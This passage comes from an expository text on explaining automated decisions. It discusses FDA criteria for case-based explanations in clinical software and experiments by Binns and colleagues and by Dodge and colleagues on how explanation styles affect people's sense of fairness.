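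A third example shows why neighbours would not be enough. The software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, uses the written mammogram report and other records to suggest what to do next. It fails because clinicians cannot see which inputs it uses, whether the developers tested it on separate data from a suitable range of patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Showing three similar patients might reveal some of the inputs, but clinicians still could not see whether the testing was adequate or which variables mattered most.

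Urgency can rule out a neighbour explanation that would otherwise be acceptable. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is critical and urgent. The software that recommended whether to admit children with bronchiolitis might be ruled out for this reason, even though it displayed a supporting past case and explained how that case differed from the current one. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many situations in health care.

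The FDA is also concerned about over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. A neighbour display may seem to support independent review but still mislead clinicians, as similar images sometimes did in the Zurich study of skin lesions. The FDA notes that developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Tests of neighbour displays should include wrong recommendations, because agreement with correct ones does not show that clinicians can review recommendations independently.

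### What people consider fair

Legal texts set out what people are entitled to, but they don't show whether an explanation makes a decision seem fair to them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, examined this question in three studies, in a laboratory and online. Participants read about fictional people affected by automated decisions to refuse them a loan or a promotion, raise the price of their car insurance, move them off an overbooked flight, or freeze their bank account on suspicion of money laundering.

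Each decision came with one of four styles of explanation:

- Input influence lists the facts about the person and how strongly each counted for or against them.
- Sensitivity describes which changes to those facts would have changed the decision.
- A case-based explanation presents the most similar case from the training data.
- A demographic explanation gives statistics on the outcomes for people in the same groups.

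The style of explanation affected participants' sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles and could compare them. When they saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. In a real dispute, someone like CK normally gets only one explanation, so its style may have little effect on how she feels about her refusal.

Binns and colleagues chose not to examine how faithfully the explanations described a model, and their scenarios were fictional, so there was no real model to describe. They also warn that an explanation style could make decisions seem more just by exploiting people's biases. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" sounds even-handed, but it gave CK nothing she could challenge.

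Dodge and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for not using the same cases for every style, which makes the ratings hard to compare. They generated explanations in all four styles from a real model and showed them to more than 160 people recruited online. The model was a logistic regression that predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, based on their race, age, current charge and criminal history. It was right about 67% of the time.

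The researchers built two kinds of unfairness into the comparison. Some participants judged a model trained on the original data, where being African American raised the predicted risk. Others judged a model trained on data adjusted to reduce this bias. The adjustment changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero would mean no effect. Participants also saw some cases in which changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. The original data contained 23 of these, all very close to the point at which the model changed its answer.

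Participants considered some explanation styles inherently less fair than others, while others increased their confidence in the model's fairness. Different styles were also better at exposing different problems, and participants' existing views about algorithms and the use of race affected their judgments. A single ranking of styles would therefore omit much of these results.

### Two readings of a low rating

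People who give a decision a low fairness rating after seeing similar past cases may be reacting to a poor explanation. Dodge and colleagues describe case-based explanations as the least "sound" of the four styles, or the least truthful about how the system works. In their experiment, the regression made its predictions without looking up the similar cases, so a defendant could reasonably find it irrelevant that certain other people had reoffended. Some people may also object to any judgment based on what others did, even if the explanation is accurate. Participants in the study by Binns and colleagues raised concerns about generalisation and dignity.

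Alternatively, the explanation may have revealed that the decision was weak. Dodge and colleagues point out that when a case is close to the model's decision boundary, a low percentage of similar cases will support the prediction. If only 55 of 100 similar defendants reoffended, a participant who rates the prediction as unfair has correctly noticed that the evidence is weak, and the low rating is a sign that the explanation worked. Showing only the supporting cases would probably raise the rating because it would hide this weakness.

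The average rating cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Imagine that participants rate equal numbers of fair and unfair decisions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Display | Fair decisions | Unfair decisions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases, if people simply dislike them | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similar cases, if they expose weak decisions | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Important features | 5 | 5 | 5 |

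In this invented example, someone who looked only at the average ratings would choose the list of features, even though it did not help anyone notice an unfair decision. The useful measure is the difference between the ratings of fair and unfair decisions, which is similar to the difference between how often lay people accepted right and wrong labels in the earlier experiments. Dodge and colleagues' design allows this comparison because it varies both the fairness of the decision and the style of explanation.

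Even a large difference would not mean that people had identified what was unfair. A split of 55 to 45 shows that a prediction was close, but many predictions are close when race made no difference. A sensitivity explanation can show directly that changing the defendant's race would change the prediction. To find the same problem from past cases, the defendant would need the model's predictions for people who differed only in race, not just their training labels.
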